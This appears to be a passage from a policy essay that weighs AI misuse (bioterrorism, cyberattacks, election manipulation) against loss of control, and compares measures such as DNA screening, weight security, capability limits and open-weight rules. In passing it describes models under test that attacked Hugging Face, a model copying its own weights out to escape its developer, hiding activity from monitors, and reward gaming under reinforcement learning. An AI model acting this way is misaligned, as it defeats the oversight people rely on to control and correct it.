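The suspicion about companies' motives also has some newer support. OpenAI published policy ideas for superintelligence in April 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that they were a real improvement on the company's earlier documents, but he also pointed to its executives' role in a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. A company can evidently warn about superintelligence while its leaders oppose regulation. That is a good reason to judge companies by the laws they support, but it doesn't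 show that the warnings caused the lobbying.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but seem useless to someone worried about an AI takeover. Their evidence consists of examples they selected, and someone looking for examples of distraction could probably find a few as well. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

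Neither paper can show how warnings about one risk affect the legislators' time or research money given to the other. That would require counting hearings, bills, grants and staff, then estimating what the totals would have been without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis in which funding for AI ethics continued as concern about extinction grew, but the funding might have grown faster without that concern. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced bills on DNA screening and on superintelligence, and neither has become law. General gridlock seems a more likely cause than competition between the two subjects, but two bills are very little evidence.

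### Whether fixing human failings would be enough

A different argument is that work on familiar problems would also deal with the risk from superintelligence. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. Society already has good reason to correct these failings, so it needs to do little separate work to prevent an AI takeover.

July's attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since ordinary monitoring would have shortened it. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that almost any technological disaster involves a human failing if one traces the decisions back far enough. That makes the claim true but of no practical use. To prevent a particular disaster, people must know which failings would cause it, and for a takeover that means studying takeovers. Better management alone would not produce monitoring that works on a model that can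 hide what it is doing.

### Measures compared

The dangers overlap more in their remedies than in public debate. This table gives the main effects of seven measures:

| Measure | Bioterrorism | Cyberattacks | Election manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Faster patching of software | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Platforms removing covert accounts | No | No | Yes | No |
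| Capability evaluations | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Protecting model files from theft | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Limits on capability | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

Protecting a model's weights is the clearest example of work that reduces both risks. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a model that copies its own weights to an outside server escapes its developer's control. Strict limits on who or what can move the weights make both theft and escape harder. These limits do little to protect elections, because anyone can already download models that persuade well.

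Capability evaluations, such as tests of hacking ability, can reveal both what a criminal could do with a model and what the model could do by itself. But a company that tests for dangerous abilities without proper containment may cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

Limits on AI capabilities would do less to prevent misuse than to reduce the risk from superintelligence, because today's models are already useful to criminals. They would do almost nothing to prevent election manipulation, because the main difficulty for manipulators is reaching voters.

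Measures against one kind of misuse can help with another. In September 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to improve the cyber defences of biotechnology companies and protect sensitive genetic data, as Starks (2026) reports in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*. The bill might also keep dangerous biological information away from people who could misuse it.

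### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders by checking whether an order contains dangerous material and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. US law already makes it easier to prosecute people who possess dangerous biological agents, even without proof that they planned a weapon (Fortune, 2026). It does not yet require every seller to screen orders before shipping.

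In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders. Their letter, Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also asks that sellers keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that screening misses. The signatories call the evidence on AI and biological threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

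The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, and Dario Amodei, who fears that AI agents could soon take over the internet. They can support the same bill despite disagreeing about superintelligence, because screening works the same way whether a dangerous order comes from an expert, a novice with a chatbot or an AI agent.

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to issue binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The Secretary would have to review the rules at least every two years. Auditors would test compliance at random intervals, and courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company.

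Congress has not passed the bill, but on 5 November the White House addressed part of the problem with a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers who violate the policy can lose eligibility for federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, though a later administration could change it. It also does not cover privately funded buyers, which is a serious gap because a terrorist is unlikely to depend on a federal grant.

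A national law could also affect other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the United States, many might screen more widely. That would be quicker than a treaty. Hopkins also warns about congressional gridlock and about companies gaining too much influence over their own regulation.

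Screening appears to be good value for money. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. Any such estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, but the cost is low enough that screening could be worthwhile even if the benefit were somewhat smaller. It would also take very little from work on superintelligence, because most of the people who would write and enforce the rules are not alignment researchers.

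### Rules that cover several dangers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers misuse and loss of control in the same document. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and asks developers to assess four risks:

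- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control.

Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to evaluate their models, protect the model files and report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious security breach, whether a thief took the model's weights or the model copied them out itself. The shared deadline is sensible because a company may not know in the first few days which of the two happened.

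The code's definition of manipulation includes distorting beliefs on a scale that could undermine democratic processes, so it covers elections at least in principle. Companies' own frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, are less consistent. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its framework in April 2025 and left political misuse to its usage rules and account bans. Anthropic's main thresholds have concerned weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

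A framework can delay a model's release, whereas an account ban comes after someone has started to misuse the model. Leaving elections out of a framework about catastrophes is defensible, since AI seems to have changed election results little so far. But a company's usage rules cannot stop the company itself from secretly using its chatbot to favour a candidate.

California's and New York's incident-reporting laws have a similar gap, because a manipulated election might never reach their thresholds for casualties or property damage. Lower thresholds would also cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and so provide more evidence about both misuse and misalignment.

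Some companies have offered more than these laws require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators about the same access as the company's internal risk teams, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. The company also proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The figure for research done by AI is mainly useful for judging how near an intelligence explosion is, but the evaluators could help with every danger in the table.

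### Proposed limits on capability

Some proposals target superintelligence directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to existing systems. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

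The original bill would be more useful against misuse because its broader ban would cover today's models and so take some tools away from criminals. It would also take those tools from hospitals and security teams, and its breadth would make it harder to pass. The narrower ban would better fit the fear of an intelligence explosion but would do much less about bioterrorism or fraud.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers voluntarily agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly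 aligned system if they could not understand it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Their proposal therefore addresses loss of control more broadly than alignment research does.

The hard part is choosing what to limit. Kaplan objects to perplexity, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make a model far more capable without breaching the limit.

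These objections are even more serious for misuse. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into networks while staying within a perplexity limit. More reinforcement learning might also worsen misalignment, since it can reward a model for satisfying a test instead of doing what people wanted. Kaplan still offered to work on shared measures.

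In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Doubtful cases would count towards the limit, so companies could not avoid it by relabelling their work. Safety research would be exempt, and a company that reached its limit could put its spare computing power into alignment or better safeguards. The limit would then also help against misuse, provided companies did not use the spare capacity to serve more customers instead.

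Any limit could also weaken defences if only some developers followed it. OpenAI uses Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the period in which the leading models can help defenders before similar models become widely available. If the leading developers stopped for six months and the others did not, their lead of four to seven months over open-weight models in cyber tests would shrink to at most a month. The others might also slow down, since they learn from the leaders' models. Still, a pause agreed only among American companies could reduce the risk from superintelligence while making cyberattacks harder to stop.

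### Open-weight models

Restricting open-weight models would limit misuse, since developers cannot enforce safeguards on them. It might also help prevent loss of control, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to have dangerous aims, and any user can give such a model goals of its own.

However, restricting open weights would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and the governments that can pressure them. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this concentration of control, and the 272 surveyed experts considered the centralization of power almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. Open weights also help alignment research by letting outside researchers examine a model directly. Restricting them to prevent bioterrorism could leave fewer people able to check whether the remaining models are safe.

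A developer can also try to keep the most dangerous skills out of a model whose weights it releases. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

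The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model kept more than four fifths of its improvement over the previous model, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. A user could also train the model on the missing material. Removing data therefore looks like a modest obstacle to criminals, and it makes the model slightly less useful to defenders looking for flaws in their own software. Removing data may work better in biology, where more of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, but a hacking score isn't evidence of that.

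Moonshot's choice reduced both risks. A model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a criminal, and less able to break into other systems if it pursues aims of its own. The choice made the model only slightly less open, since anyone can still download, study and modify it.

If the United States strictly banned its companies from releasing model weights, companies elsewhere, such as China's Moonshot, could still release theirs. The ban would therefore have a smaller benefit than the case against open weights suggests, and it would still concentrate power further among American developers. The case for a restriction is stronger if several countries adopt it, or if it covers only models with a demonstrated ability to do serious harm.

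### Keeping a model inside the company

A company can also withhold its strongest model, so that criminals cannot use it unless they steal it. This does much less to prevent loss of control, as became clear when models still being tested attacked Hugging Face.

Secrecy may even make control harder. Westover and Sheffield point out that giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If a company never releases a model to customers, outside researchers have fewer chances to notice its faults, and defenders cannot use it to find weaknesses in their systems. The company also gains an advantage that nobody else can measure. A government might feel safer because no dangerous product was on sale, and not realise how quickly the company's internal models were improving.

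Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A company can give approved security specialists early access, as OpenAI does, and let independent evaluators examine models it does not release. Anthropic's plan for evaluators would be most valuable for those models, but the company could withdraw the access it grants. A legal right of access would be more reliable, and it would have to cover models that a company uses only internally.
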